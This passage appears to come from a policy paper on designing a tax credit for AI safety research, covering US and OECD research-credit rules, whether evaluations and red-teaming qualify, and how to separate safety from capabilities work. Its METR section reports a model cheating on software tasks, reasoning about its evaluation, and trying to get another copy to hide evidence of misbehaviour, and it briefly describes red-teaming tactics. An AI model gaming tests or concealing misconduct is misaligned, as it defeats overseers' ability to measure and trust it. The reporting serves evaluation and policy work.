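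Record-keeping is another problem. According to the draft, Amazon has declined to report research spending separately in its financial reports, arguing that it researches, develops and maintains products simultaneously and so can't divide the spending precisely. Yet the company does report research tax credits in its accounts. An AI developer might likewise find it hard to separate safety research from other work, but try to do so if a credit gave it a reason.

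### The US discovery test

The United States briefly had a novelty requirement of its own. Treasury proposed it in 1998 and adopted it on January 3, 2001. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred* (2002) preserves the text, which required a company to seek knowledge that "exceeds, expands, or refines the common knowledge of skilled professionals" in a field. Common knowledge meant what those professionals should have known after a reasonable investigation. The advance could be small, and the company didn't have to succeed.

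In one of Treasury's examples, a manufacturer wants to make a better widget from a material it has never used. It doesn't know how, but skilled professionals would have found the answer through a reasonable investigation. The company could deduct the cost of working it out but couldn't claim the credit. An AI developer that spent months rediscovering a published method for filtering training data would have been in the same position.

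A company could prove it had met the test by obtaining a patent. Alternatively, it could write down at the start what it hoped to learn and why it believed this went beyond common knowledge. If it did so, cooperated with the IRS, and had credible evidence that it had then done the research, the government had to disprove the claim.

Companies objected strongly, and Treasury suspended the rules after four weeks. In December 2001 it proposed new ones without the discovery test. Its *Treasury Issues Research Credit Regulations* called the test the greatest source of controversy between taxpayers and the IRS, and said that it wasn't in the statute and that both sides found it hard to apply. Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill also wanted more businesses to qualify, to encourage growth and jobs.

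In 1986, Congress limited the credit to research that discovers technological information, and the legal argument was about what Congress meant. The IRS's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2001) concluded that Congress wanted to exclude non-technological research. Earlier hearings had discussed claims by fast food restaurants, fashion designers and hair stylists. The IRS found no sign that Congress also wanted to require a scientific discovery.

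The replacement rule, which Treasury made final in January 2004, judges uncertainty by the information available to the company. The IRS's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2004) records that some commenters feared the discovery test might return through a provision excluding solutions that were "readily discernible and applicable". Treasury removed that wording too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company no longer has to seek anything beyond common knowledge.

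The test's defenders included Wamsley (2001), a recent law graduate who had published an article on the subject. *Writer Sends Copy of Article on Final Research Credit Regs*, Wamsley's letter to the IRS, argued that research which expands common knowledge probably benefits outsiders more, and that companies are less likely to do it without a credit because it is also riskier. The letter gave no estimates of either effect, but its reasoning fits the earlier case for favouring exploratory safety research.

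Most of the objections that ended the discovery test would not apply to a safety credit. Congress could write the requirement into the statute, and the purpose would be to reduce harm, not to help as many businesses as possible. The requirement would still be difficult to apply. Britain offers some evidence that a tax authority can manage a similar standard. The OECD's draft describes British guidance based on whether a competent professional could readily deduce the solution, but the guidance doesn't show how consistently officials apply it.

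### When rivals solve the same problem in secret

Suppose Matrix, the imaginary developer from earlier examples, spends $10 million developing a defence against users who disguise dangerous requests as fiction. The defence works, but a rival has already spent $10 million developing the same one and is using it secretly. With a 25% credit, the government would pay $5 million if both companies qualified and $2.5 million if only the rival did.

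Taken literally, the OECD's novelty criterion would exclude Matrix because the industry already uses the method. The 2001 US test would have allowed Matrix's claim. In another Treasury example, a company develops a stronger bridge using a method that turns out to be identical to a competitor's trade secret. The company's research can still qualify because skilled professionals could not reasonably have known the secret. Today's US rule would also let Matrix qualify if the information available to it left the answer uncertain.

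Excluding Matrix from the credit would save money but wouldn't prevent the duplication, since Matrix couldn't have known about the rival's work. The exclusion would also make every claim riskier for reasons outside the company's control. The IRS would have to compare confidential research files from competing companies, and it couldn't easily explain its decision without revealing the rival's secret. The public would still benefit from Matrix's work, because two models would resist the attack instead of one.

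Wamsley argued that repeating secret research benefits outsiders much more than repeating published research. A developer can also avoid repeating published research by reading it. The best rule for a safety credit is therefore probably the 2001 standard, under which a developer should make a reasonable search of public knowledge before it begins, and competitors' secrets should not count against it. Testing whether a published defence works on a substantially different model could still qualify if the developer couldn't tell from the published evidence.

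### Recording safety as an objective

The manual treats the purpose of research separately from whether something is research. It classifies government research budgets by socio-economic objective, with categories such as health, energy, the environment and defence. A government could add AI safety as a category or as a label within an existing one. Applicants for the tax credit could then state whether a project was research and, separately, whether its main objective was to reduce harm from AI.

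This would at least produce better statistics. Official figures are too coarse to measure investment even in AI as a whole, so *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by applying coefficients for how much of broader spending relates to AI. A similar coefficient for safety might give a rough national total, but the IRS couldn't use it to decide whether one of Matrix's projects qualified.

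Classifying individual projects is possible, at least for public funding. *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) trained a machine-learning model on researchers' own judgements of how their work related to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, then applied it to descriptions of publicly funded projects. It found that funding could serve several goals at once. Dual-use work also serves more than one goal, so a form that allowed only one main objective would leave out part of its purpose.

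A bigger difficulty is that developers could relabel product work as safety research to earn the credit, just as they could name a product in an interpretability plan to pass the US test. The tax authority would need to check a project's stated objective against evidence that is harder to rewrite, such as what the researchers measured and what the company did with the results.

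## Are model evaluations and red-teaming research or routine testing?

Model evaluations and red-teaming can be either research or routine testing. Under the US rules, testing can earn the research credit while a developer is still finding out whether a model's design works, but not when the developer is only checking a finished model against a fixed standard. The OECD's definition gives similar results. The tests a developer runs just before releasing a model are borderline, so a safety credit that copied either definition might not cover them.

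### The rules on testing

Section 41 excludes "routine or ordinary testing or inspections for quality control". The eCFR rules give the example of a manufacturer that wants to paint its widgets green. The maker of its spraying machines tells it to buy new nozzles, and the manufacturer tests whether they work as specified. That is routine testing, because the machine maker had already solved the problem. A developer that bought a commercial content filter and checked that it blocked what the vendor promised would also be doing routine testing.

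The regulation under section 174, which determines whether a cost is research expenditure at all, defines quality control more precisely. It covers checking whether "particular units of materials or products conform to specified parameters", but not testing whether a product's design is appropriate (Code of Federal Regulations (2012)). Treasury added that distinction in 1994, after commenters asked it to confirm that research includes "validation testing", which checks that a design meets its objectives (Federal Register (1994)). The later text in Tax Notes keeps the distinction.

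The exclusion for work after commercial production can apply even before a launch. Under the rules in the eCFR, production begins once a product is ready for commercial sale or use, or meets the company's own basic functional and economic requirements. Suppose an AI company finishes training a model in March, decides it is good enough to sell, and spends April testing it for dangerous abilities before a launch in May. An IRS examiner could argue that the April tests came after production began and so don't qualify. The company could reply that its safety framework prohibits a release until the model passes, so the model wasn't ready for sale. That reply would be convincing only if the company actually holds back models that fail.

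Section 174 has no such cut-off. In *Research Expenditures* (2014), the IRS refused requests to stop counting costs as research once commercial production begins. A cost can count after that point if the company is still uncertain about the product's design. So some testing can be deductible as research without earning the credit.

The OECD's rule is broader and vaguer. Its Frascati Manual normally excludes "testing and standardisation", according to the University of Oxford's *Frascati definition of research*. But in its draft software guidance, the OECD judges each phase of a project by the uncertainty that phase is meant to resolve, so a developer would need to record why it ran a test as well as the score.

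### Is a pre-release test a test of the design?

A factory inspects individual brake pads because one may be thinner than the next, even if the design is perfect. Exact copies of a model, however, all behave the same way, apart from any randomness built into their answers. When Matrix tests a new model for dangerous abilities, it is checking whether the training produced a model it can safely sell, not whether one copy is defective.

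On this reading, most pre-release evaluation is design testing, so the section 174 exclusion for quality control wouldn't apply to it. Quality control for AI would be a much smaller category, covering work such as checking that a model's file wasn't corrupted on its way to a data centre, or that a compressed version for phones gave the same answers as the original.

The argument is good but may not be enough to earn the credit. Section 41 separately excludes "routine or ordinary" testing, without a matching sentence about design, and requires a process of experimentation. If a developer runs the same 40 tests on every model, with pass marks fixed in advance and no plan to change anything unless a test fails, an examiner could reasonably call the testing routine.

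Courts may also find the distinction difficult. A commentary in the National Law Review criticised a court for classifying a company's tests as quality control because the company used industry standards alongside its own. The commentary argued that the court had confused experimental testing with quality control, which happens after a company has designed the product. The court's reasoning would be unfortunate for AI safety because a developer would weaken its tax claim by using a recognised test, whose results others could compare, instead of a private one.

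### Six kinds of testing

| Activity | US research credit | OECD definition | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing an evaluation method | Usually passes | Passes | Having no plan to use the method, which fails the US test |
| Building a new benchmark | Passes for unsolved design problems only | Same | Needing a new way to score answers |
| Running an established suite before release | Doubtful | Usually fails | **A failure that leads to redesign** |
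| Open-ended red-teaming | Passes if it is part of improving the model | Usually passes | Starting after the model is on sale |
| Scripted red-teaming | Usually fails | Usually fails | **A failure that leads to redesign** |
| Monitoring after release | Fails | Usually fails | **A failure that leads to a new version** |

**Inventing an evaluation method.** Suppose researchers want a way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. They train several small models to hide a skill, then compare three methods of exposing it. Like the flattery detector, the best method is one the company will use on its own models. The exclusion for commercial production applies to the method separately from the model, so the researchers could test the method on a model that has been on sale for a year without triggering the exclusion.

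Building a new benchmark means writing a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. The closest equivalent in the IRS examples is an aircraft maker building a test bed for $5 million. None of the construction cost counts as research if the company already knows how to build the test bed, and only $50,000 counts if it spends that much resolving uncertainties about the design. The example concerns physical property, but the same reasoning would exclude most of the cost of writing 2,000 chemistry questions to an established pattern. Working out how to score answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together could qualify.

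The aircraft maker can also treat the test bed's depreciation, its gradual loss of value, as research expenditure for the aircraft it tests. But the IRS notes that depreciation doesn't count towards the research credit. A safety credit with the same rule would cover inventing a better benchmark but little of the work of building one.

Whether running an established test suite counts as research depends on when and why the developer runs it. If Matrix uses a suite of 1,000 dangerous requests to compare three ways of training a model to refuse, the suite is a measuring instrument in an experiment, and the cost of running it should qualify. If Matrix runs the suite again on the finished model, the run may cost the same, but its purpose is closer to inspection. Matrix could call this final run a fourth round of the experiment, and an examiner would have to check whether Matrix was still considering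 alternatives.

In **open-ended red-teaming**, testers start without knowing which attacks will work. A tester who gets a refusal might translate the request into another language, then break it into five innocent-looking questions. This can be systematic trial and error, but the claim for the credit is weakened because the testers are comparing attacks, whereas section 41 is about comparing ways to improve a product. A red team that sends its findings to engineers who then try different defences has a much better claim than one that only writes a report. If Matrix spends $600,000 finding weaknesses and $1.4 million comparing ways to fix them, it could reasonably treat the whole $2 million as one project.

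Boeing made a related argument in its comments on Treasury's proposed section 174 rules, saying that flight tests of a complete aircraft were an indispensable part of its research because they ensured that the design was safe. Boeing had a financial interest, but some faults do appear only when the parts work together. Under the final IRS rules, testing how an experimental component fits into an otherwise established product can count as research. That would help a developer that tests whether a new filter works with an existing model by attacking the complete chatbot.

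In scripted red-teaming, a developer might keep 5,000 prompts that once defeated its safeguards and run them on every new version of its model. This is useful because an update can bring back an old weakness, but it is about as close to the nozzle example as AI testing gets. Rerunning the script is not research, though writing it may have been.

Section 41 excludes routine data collection and research done after commercial production begins. Counting how often users of a released model try to obtain malware falls under both exclusions. Evaluations that a developer finishes after launch, as OpenAI did with its test of GPT-4o's persuasiveness, would have trouble qualifying because of the second exclusion. Building a new monitoring tool could qualify because the tool can be its own business component.

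### When a test fails

When a test fails, the work that follows can count as research. In an IRS example, a company builds a custom machine for a customer, and one component fails a quality-control test because of its design. The company spends $8,000 redesigning and retesting the component, all of which is research expenditure. Another $2,000 to produce the corrected component is not, because the company has resolved the uncertainty about the design by then. Nothing in the example suggests that the original quality-control test was research.

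Suppose Matrix spends $400,000 running an established test suite before release and finds that the model gives dangerous chemistry advice when users write in Welsh. Its engineers then spend $3 million on a repair, comparing new training methods and retesting the results. The repair work should qualify if they keep the records that courts expect. A 25% safety credit that copied these rules would pay Matrix $750,000 for the repair but nothing for the test that found the fault, so Matrix would have received no credit if the model had passed.

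If Matrix finds the Welsh problem after release, the cost of the repair may still count as research expenditure under section 174, but it can qualify for the research credit only if the repair is part of an improved version.

One advantage of this arrangement is that it makes failing a test cheaper. A developer that expects help paying for repairs has slightly less reason to choose an easy test. But the arrangement doesn't pay the developer to look harder for faults, and a developer can still avoid repair costs by not finding any.

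Retesting is also less informative for a model than for a machine because a model, unlike a redesigned component, can learn to pass a test. After engineers train a model on its failures in one test suite, it may do better on that suite without becoming safer elsewhere. A safety credit that covers retesting should therefore also cover the cost of new test questions.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

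Running an established suite can give uncertain results, even though it sounds like the most routine of these activities. In June 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an existing suite of software tasks to estimate its "50% time horizon" (METR, 2026). eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

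GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
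|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate, 11,400 hours, is about 24 times the lowest and equal to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to a scale that reads 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 when they wear boots. METR didn't consider any of the estimates robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

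METR's estimates were already imprecise. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Running more trials could narrow such a range, but it wouldn't settle whether a successful cheat should count as a success.

Tests of a model's behaviour may be harder to trust than tests of its skill. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, but warned that if future models showed much less misbehaviour, they might just have learned to avoid detection, and that a traditional pre-release evaluation couldn't rule this out.

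This is good evidence that a suite doesn't become routine merely because it already exists, but weaker evidence that every run is research. Section 41 concerns uncertainty about how to develop or improve a product, and a wide confidence interval isn't an experiment. If Matrix got METR's three numbers, wrote down 11.3 and launched its model, it would have done little more than an inspection. It would have a much stronger claim if it investigated the gap between the numbers. METR believes prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so Matrix could vary both, compare ways of detecting cheating, and use the results to improve its evaluation method.

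### Should a safety credit name testing as eligible?

A drafter could keep the exclusion for routine testing, on the grounds that release testing is a cost of selling a product. Carmakers don't get a research credit for inspecting brakes, and an AI developer that sells a model to banks and hospitals already has commercial reasons to check it. Much of the money would pay for tests that developers had planned anyway. Suppose a developer spends $12 million a year on release testing. A 25% credit would cost the government $3 million even if the developer did no extra testing. If the credit led it to spend 20% more on testing, the government would pay $3.6 million for $2.4 million of extra testing.

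Developers could also inflate their claims for testing. They could run a suite ten times when two would do, or claim the credit for ordinary product benchmarks by calling them evaluations. Even METR's suite measures how well a model writes software, and a developer might advertise a high score. A statute would need to tie the word "evaluation" to harm, which would be difficult to draft.

The alternative is to name evaluation and red-teaming as eligible whether or not they are research. Excluding inspection makes sense for a general research credit, but a safety credit is meant to reduce harm, and a thorough run of an old test can do that as well as a new test can. Paying only for new tests could also give developers a reason to modify their tests every year, which would make it harder for outsiders to compare one model with the next.

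Naming the activity would also avoid many arguments about whether a particular run was routine. An examiner could more easily check that a developer had tested a model's ability to help make biological weapons than decide whether the testers had been uncertain enough.

Drug testing offers a partial precedent. The orphan drug credit explicitly covers clinical testing, and the eCFR rules for the ordinary research credit make an exception for it. A company can claim for testing a drug before US production begins, even if the drug is already on sale abroad. It can also claim after approval if it is testing a new use, dose or delivery method that needs separate approval from the Food and Drug Administration. But a clinical trial is an experiment with an unknown outcome, so it resembles a first evaluation of a new model more than a repeat run of the same script. There is also no equivalent regulator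 to decide when an AI model's use is new.

The case for naming some testing in the law is stronger, but the category should be narrow. A safety credit could cover evaluations and red-teaming for dangerous abilities or behaviour in a new or substantially changed model, up to the decision to release it and regardless of the results. Most of this arguably counts as design testing already, so the law would resolve a doubt in the developer's favour. The credit would also cover both finding and fixing faults. Repeat tests of an unchanged model and routine monitoring would remain ineligible, but the credit could cover investigating and repairing a fault found through monitoring.

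The hardest part would be defining "substantially changed". Developers update their models often, and a small round of extra training could make last month's tests claimable again. Limiting how much of a developer's total claim could come from testing would reduce the incentive to do this, though it would penalise a company that tested unusually thoroughly. The credit would still pay for some tests that developers would have run anyway, including any that the law requires.

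## Can the law tell safety research from capabilities research?

No single test can reliably tell safety research from capabilities research. A law could sort projects by the developer's purpose, but developers can easily claim to be working on safety. It could list qualifying activities, but the same activity can serve either end. It could compare a project's measured effects on safety and capability, but many kinds of safety work have no agreed measure of success. A list of excluded activities would catch some of the claims for the credit that get past these tests.

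The tests give different results in two cases. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. RLHF began as alignment research, a way to teach a system what people want when nobody can write the goal as a formula. It also turned models that only continued text into chatbots that people would pay for.

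The other example is an interpretability study at Matrix, the imaginary developer. Researchers trace which parts of a model produce its answers, hoping to find the source of a dangerous behavior. They discover that a fifth of the model's components contribute almost nothing. Engineers remove them, which makes the model 15% cheaper to run.

| Test | Evidence from the claimant | RLHF | Interpretability study |
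|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Plans, budgets and internal messages | Passes if safety was the main aim | Passes, but removing the components doesn't |
| Named activity | Time records and computing logs | Passes if the list includes alignment | Passes |
| Measured effect | Safety and capability scores before and after | Depends on what the feedback rewarded | Shows no safety gain |

### Purpose

Under a purpose test, a project would qualify if its main aim was to make AI less likely to cause harm. A company can easily tailor a project plan to a tax claim, so an examiner would want records that the company made for other reasons. For RLHF, the best evidence may be the instructions to the people who compared the model's answers. The aim was safety if the developer told them to prefer a refusal when a user asks for a poison, but not if it told them to prefer code that runs faster.

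Instructions to raters often cover both safety and capabilities. A rater might mark an answer down because it is dangerous, wrong, rude or too long, and the developer may use all of those judgements in one training run. That run serves both purposes, but under a test of main purpose it would qualify for either the whole credit or none.

A developer could also sincerely claim that its entire training budget had a safety purpose, if it believed that it had to build powerful AI before less well-intentioned competitors did. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) discusses research teams that might argue this on the grounds that their own motives are the purest. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and think that spending more on safety research might reduce risk better. A tax examiner, however, would have to decide whether the developer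 believed the argument rather than whether it was right.

The identity of the researchers is weak evidence too. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safetywashing* that people often label research as relevant to safety by default when it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. A 25% credit would give a developer a reason to move product engineers into its safety department.

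The purpose test handles the interpretability study fairly well. Matrix began the study to find a dangerous behavior and didn't expect it to lead to a cheaper model, so the study would keep its credit. Removing the components wouldn't earn one, because Matrix did that to cut costs. Requiring Matrix to repay the credit once the study proved profitable would discourage developers from funding research with unpredictable results.

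### Named activities

If the law lists the kinds of work that qualify, such as red-teaming or interpretability, the examiner does not have to judge motives. The developer produces time records, computing logs and technical reports to show that it did the listed work. Both American proposals rely heavily on named fields or categories.

Developers may not have records that separate safety research from their other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated about 6% of its research computing went to safety, based on best-effort labels for a single week. The company states in its registration statement for US securities regulators that it plans and assesses computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A tax credit would give developers a reason to keep better records, but also to apply the safety label loosely.

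Even with perfect records, research can be hard to classify because the same technique can serve safety or capabilities. Matrix could use the same RLHF software, staff and chips to teach a model refusals in the morning and better coding in the afternoon. If the law lists "alignment research" as qualifying work, both arguably qualify. Listing "training a model to refuse dangerous requests" instead would cover only the morning's work, but such narrow wording would also exclude safety methods that nobody has invented yet.

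The meaning of a named field can also change. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. Ren and colleagues found that researchers increasingly used the term for giving a model feedback on its reasoning process and improving its mathematics. A statute that listed scalable oversight without defining it could have subsidised training models to do mathematics.

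The interpretability study easily passes an activity test. The danger is that removing the components also passes if Matrix calls it an application of interpretability.

### Measured effect

An effect test would judge research by what it did to the model. The main concept behind it comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika, who say that research has a capabilities externality when it pursues a safety goal but also makes a model more capable in general. RLHF is one of their examples. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model on users' preferences about summaries, answers and code can make it smarter. Truthfulness is another, because a developer can make a model say fewer false things by making it more accurate, which is ordinary capabilities research. They suggest that safety researchers instead work on honesty or on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

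Capabilities research can improve safety too. Training a model on more general data before adapting it to a task makes it more accurate and can also make it more robust. A more capable model may avoid some accidents but do more damage if someone misuses it, so the overall effect is mixed. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore don't treat capability as bad, but they want safety research to improve safety by more than ordinary progress would have.

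To show this, they recommend measuring how much a method improves both a safety score and general capability. Suppose a Matrix model resists 70% of attempts to get around its safeguards and scores 60% on a general test. Method A raises resistance to 85% and leaves the general score at 60%. Method B raises resistance by the same amount but also raises the general score to 68%, which is a capabilities externality.

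Hendrycks and Mazeika write about improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but a statute couldn't use a literal ratio, because method A's would be 15 divided by zero and method B's would depend on the difficulty of the general test that Matrix chose. A law could more sensibly set a minimum gain in safety and a maximum gain in capability.

### Which safety benchmarks tracked capability?

The effect test also needs safety scores that measure something other than capability. Ren and colleagues tested whether common safety benchmarks do this. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

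Their main analysis had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination along which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
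3. They compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to capability was about as closely related to it as another capability test. The researchers considered correlations below 40% low. In the results below, a higher score always means a safer model.

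| What the benchmark measured | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in oversight research | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding US stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting human-written attacks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
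| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A developer could raise its score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by training a bigger model. But flattery and dangerous knowledge tended to get worse as models became more capable, so reducing them required more than ordinary development.

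Small choices in measurement greatly changed how closely calibration scores tracked accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in language models because its formula combines calibration with accuracy. A purer measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks measured something distinct, and that researchers had to check the correlations.

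Warnings from a benchmark's creators didn't prevent misuse either. BBQ, a test of bias, includes questions with clear answers as a comparison for its ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind used them as a safety measure.

The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the models tested, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, and the correlations may have changed. Ren and colleagues noted that ANLI, an older test of resistance to misleading text, may once have measured something distinct from general performance, but that the two had become hard to tell apart. They advised developers to recheck benchmarks regularly as training methods changed. If a tax law named approved benchmarks, that list would also need regular rechecking.

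### From benchmarks to tax claims

A high correlation doesn't disqualify every project that uses the benchmark. Ren and colleagues compared different models, whereas a tax claim concerns one project. If Matrix keeps the same base model and changes only the last stage of training, a better TruthfulQA score can't come from using a bigger model. Ren and colleagues doubted that such comparisons would last as a voluntary norm, because people are under pressure to raise scores on a popular safety measure by any means. But a tax authority could make the comparison a condition of the credit.

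A benchmark can also be a poor measure of safety when its correlation with general capabilities is low or negative. Matrix could improve its score on dangerous biological knowledge by training a model that knows less about everything. The developer would therefore have to report the capability result as well, so that an examiner could see whether it had made the model safer or only less capable.

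Measuring effects can distinguish safety research from capabilities research when both are called RLHF. Training a model on general preferences would probably raise its MT-Bench score, which is weak evidence of safety. Training it to refuse dangerous requests could qualify for the credit if the model resisted more attacks and its MT-Bench score hardly changed.

The effect test has little to measure in interpretability research, which Ren and colleagues left out because it had no well-established benchmarks. Matrix's study didn't change the model, so the scores before and after would be identical. The only measurable change came later, when the engineers made the model cheaper. A strict effect test would also exclude honest experiments that didn't work, even though failed research qualifies under both the US and OECD definitions.

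A drafter could avoid this, and still stop some of the worst claims, by requiring measurements but not success. Where suitable benchmarks exist, a developer would report both safety and capability scores, and would lose the credit only if capability rose substantially and safety didn't.

### Spillovers and a fixed share of computing

Gan's economic model gives another reason to find out whether safety work also advances capability. In the model, a developer initially uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. A regulator then changes these shares to minimise the risk of catastrophe. The regulator must keep customers' loss of services below a cap and cannot delay any advance in capability by more than 12 months.

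The regulator has to fix the shares before it knows how safety research works, so Gan tests them under 13 assumptions. Three of these include a spillover, meaning that a unit of computing used for safety research advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit used for capabilities research. In the ten cases without a spillover, the risk of catastrophe under the regulator's choice is at most 0.28 percentage points higher than under the best fixed shares it could have chosen with full information. With a spillover, the gap reaches 5.90 points in Gan's main case, where the regulator puts 14.5% of computing into safety.

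The gap arises because a spillover reduces what customers lose at a given safety share. On Gan's assumptions, raising the share from 5% to 14.5% would speed up capabilities research by just under 2%. Customers would get better models sooner, which would make up for some of the services they lost. The regulator could therefore have set a higher share within the same cap, but it had already fixed the share. In the main case, knowing in advance whether there was a spillover would remove the whole gap, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive wouldn't reduce it at all.

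These figures assume a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed and a one-fifth spillover. Gan models a required share of computing, not a tax credit, but the point about cost applies to both. If safety work also improves a developer's next product, the developer recovers part of the expense and needs a smaller subsidy. A flat 25% credit would be too generous for projects with large spillovers, unless the law counted only part of their cost.

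### Would developers bother to mislabel their work?

Arbel doesn't expect much abuse, arguing that AI companies' incentives to invest in capabilities are already saturated, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into capabilities research would be economically irrational. A company that tried this would also risk its reputation.

A developer that spends billions on capabilities is unlikely to set up a sham safety laboratory to get another $10 million. But it can claim the credit for work it would have done anyway, which requires no scheme and diverts no money.

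Suppose Matrix already plans to spend $40 million on RLHF to make its next chatbot more helpful. It calls this work alignment research, a description some researchers would accept, and spends $500,000 documenting the claim. A 25% credit is worth $10 million, so Matrix gains $9.5 million without changing its research. The risk to its reputation would be small, because the description is defensible and outsiders might never see the claim.

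Arbel's reply is also in tension with the claim that a credit would change how companies assign their engineers. A credit large enough to do that is also large enough to get a company's tax department to relabel the engineers' existing work as safety research, which costs much less than reassigning them.

If Arbel is right that capabilities incentives are saturated, relabelling would waste public money but wouldn't speed up capabilities research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives a reason to worry about more than waste. In its model, competing developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Cheaper computing power can make everyone less safe, because developers may use it to race harder.

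When the developers are identical, cheaper computing reduces safety if θ > α/β. α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to the computing spent on each, and θ measures how much safety a developer loses as performance rises. If α and β are equal, cheaper computing reduces safety when θ > 1, which means that a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by more than 1% if safety spending stays the same.

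Subsidising a careful developer doesn't necessarily improve safety. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a company only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often made disaster more likely. A large enough subsidy for a single company did improve safety, because its rivals could no longer compete, which left it free to be careful.

The model covers a subsidy for all computing, so it applies to a safety credit only to the extent that companies can claim the credit for capabilities research. If Matrix can relabel one capabilities project it had already planned, it receives a windfall. But if it can relabel any project, every extra dollar of capabilities research costs it 75 cents and the credit becomes a general research subsidy, which is the main thing a definition of safety research must prevent.

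### A list of excluded activities

The law could also exclude some kinds of work outright, whatever the developer calls them. Section 41 already excludes market research and routine data collection. A safety credit could exclude training a larger general-purpose model, improving performance at coding or mathematics, making a model cheaper to run, and building systems that automate AI research. A developer would have to show from its computing logs and technical reports that its claim included none of this work.

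Automated research is the newest candidate. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggested how this might work. The government would specify which automated research activities were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A developer that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely.

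The paper by Fist and colleagues isn't a tax proposal, and its thresholds are only illustrations, such as an AI system that develops an efficient attack on a major encryption method or a model that improves faster than a set rate. They recommend that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, develop guidelines in advance, but they don't argue that current automation justifies applying them.

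Such thresholds would be awkward in a tax credit because a developer might not know until after doing the research whether it had crossed one, and therefore whether its spending qualified. A tax law would do better to describe the excluded work, such as building a system that designs and runs experiments to improve general-purpose models.

Even that exclusion would need care, because automated research can also serve safety. Fist and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas for an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Excluding all automated research would deny the credit to such work. The law could instead exclude the cost of building the automated researcher and allow the cost of running it on a safety problem. The developer could still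 use the tool for capabilities research, but the credit wouldn't have paid to build it.

A stricter law might exclude any work that uses a frontier model, but this could rule out research on problems that may appear only in newer models, such as the reasoning about its own evaluation that METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, a post on LessWrong, describes a view on which this loss would be small, because researchers can do much of the important safety work with theory or with older models such as GPT-2. Hendrycks and Mazeika also doubt that safety researchers need to advance capabilities themselves. A better rule would exclude the cost of creating a frontier model but allow safety experiments on it.

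Exclusions would help with both examples. RLHF to improve coding would be ineligible even if Matrix called it alignment, while training a model to refuse dangerous requests could still qualify. The interpretability study would remain eligible, but removing components to save money would not qualify. A single training run that taught both refusals and coding would still be hard to classify.

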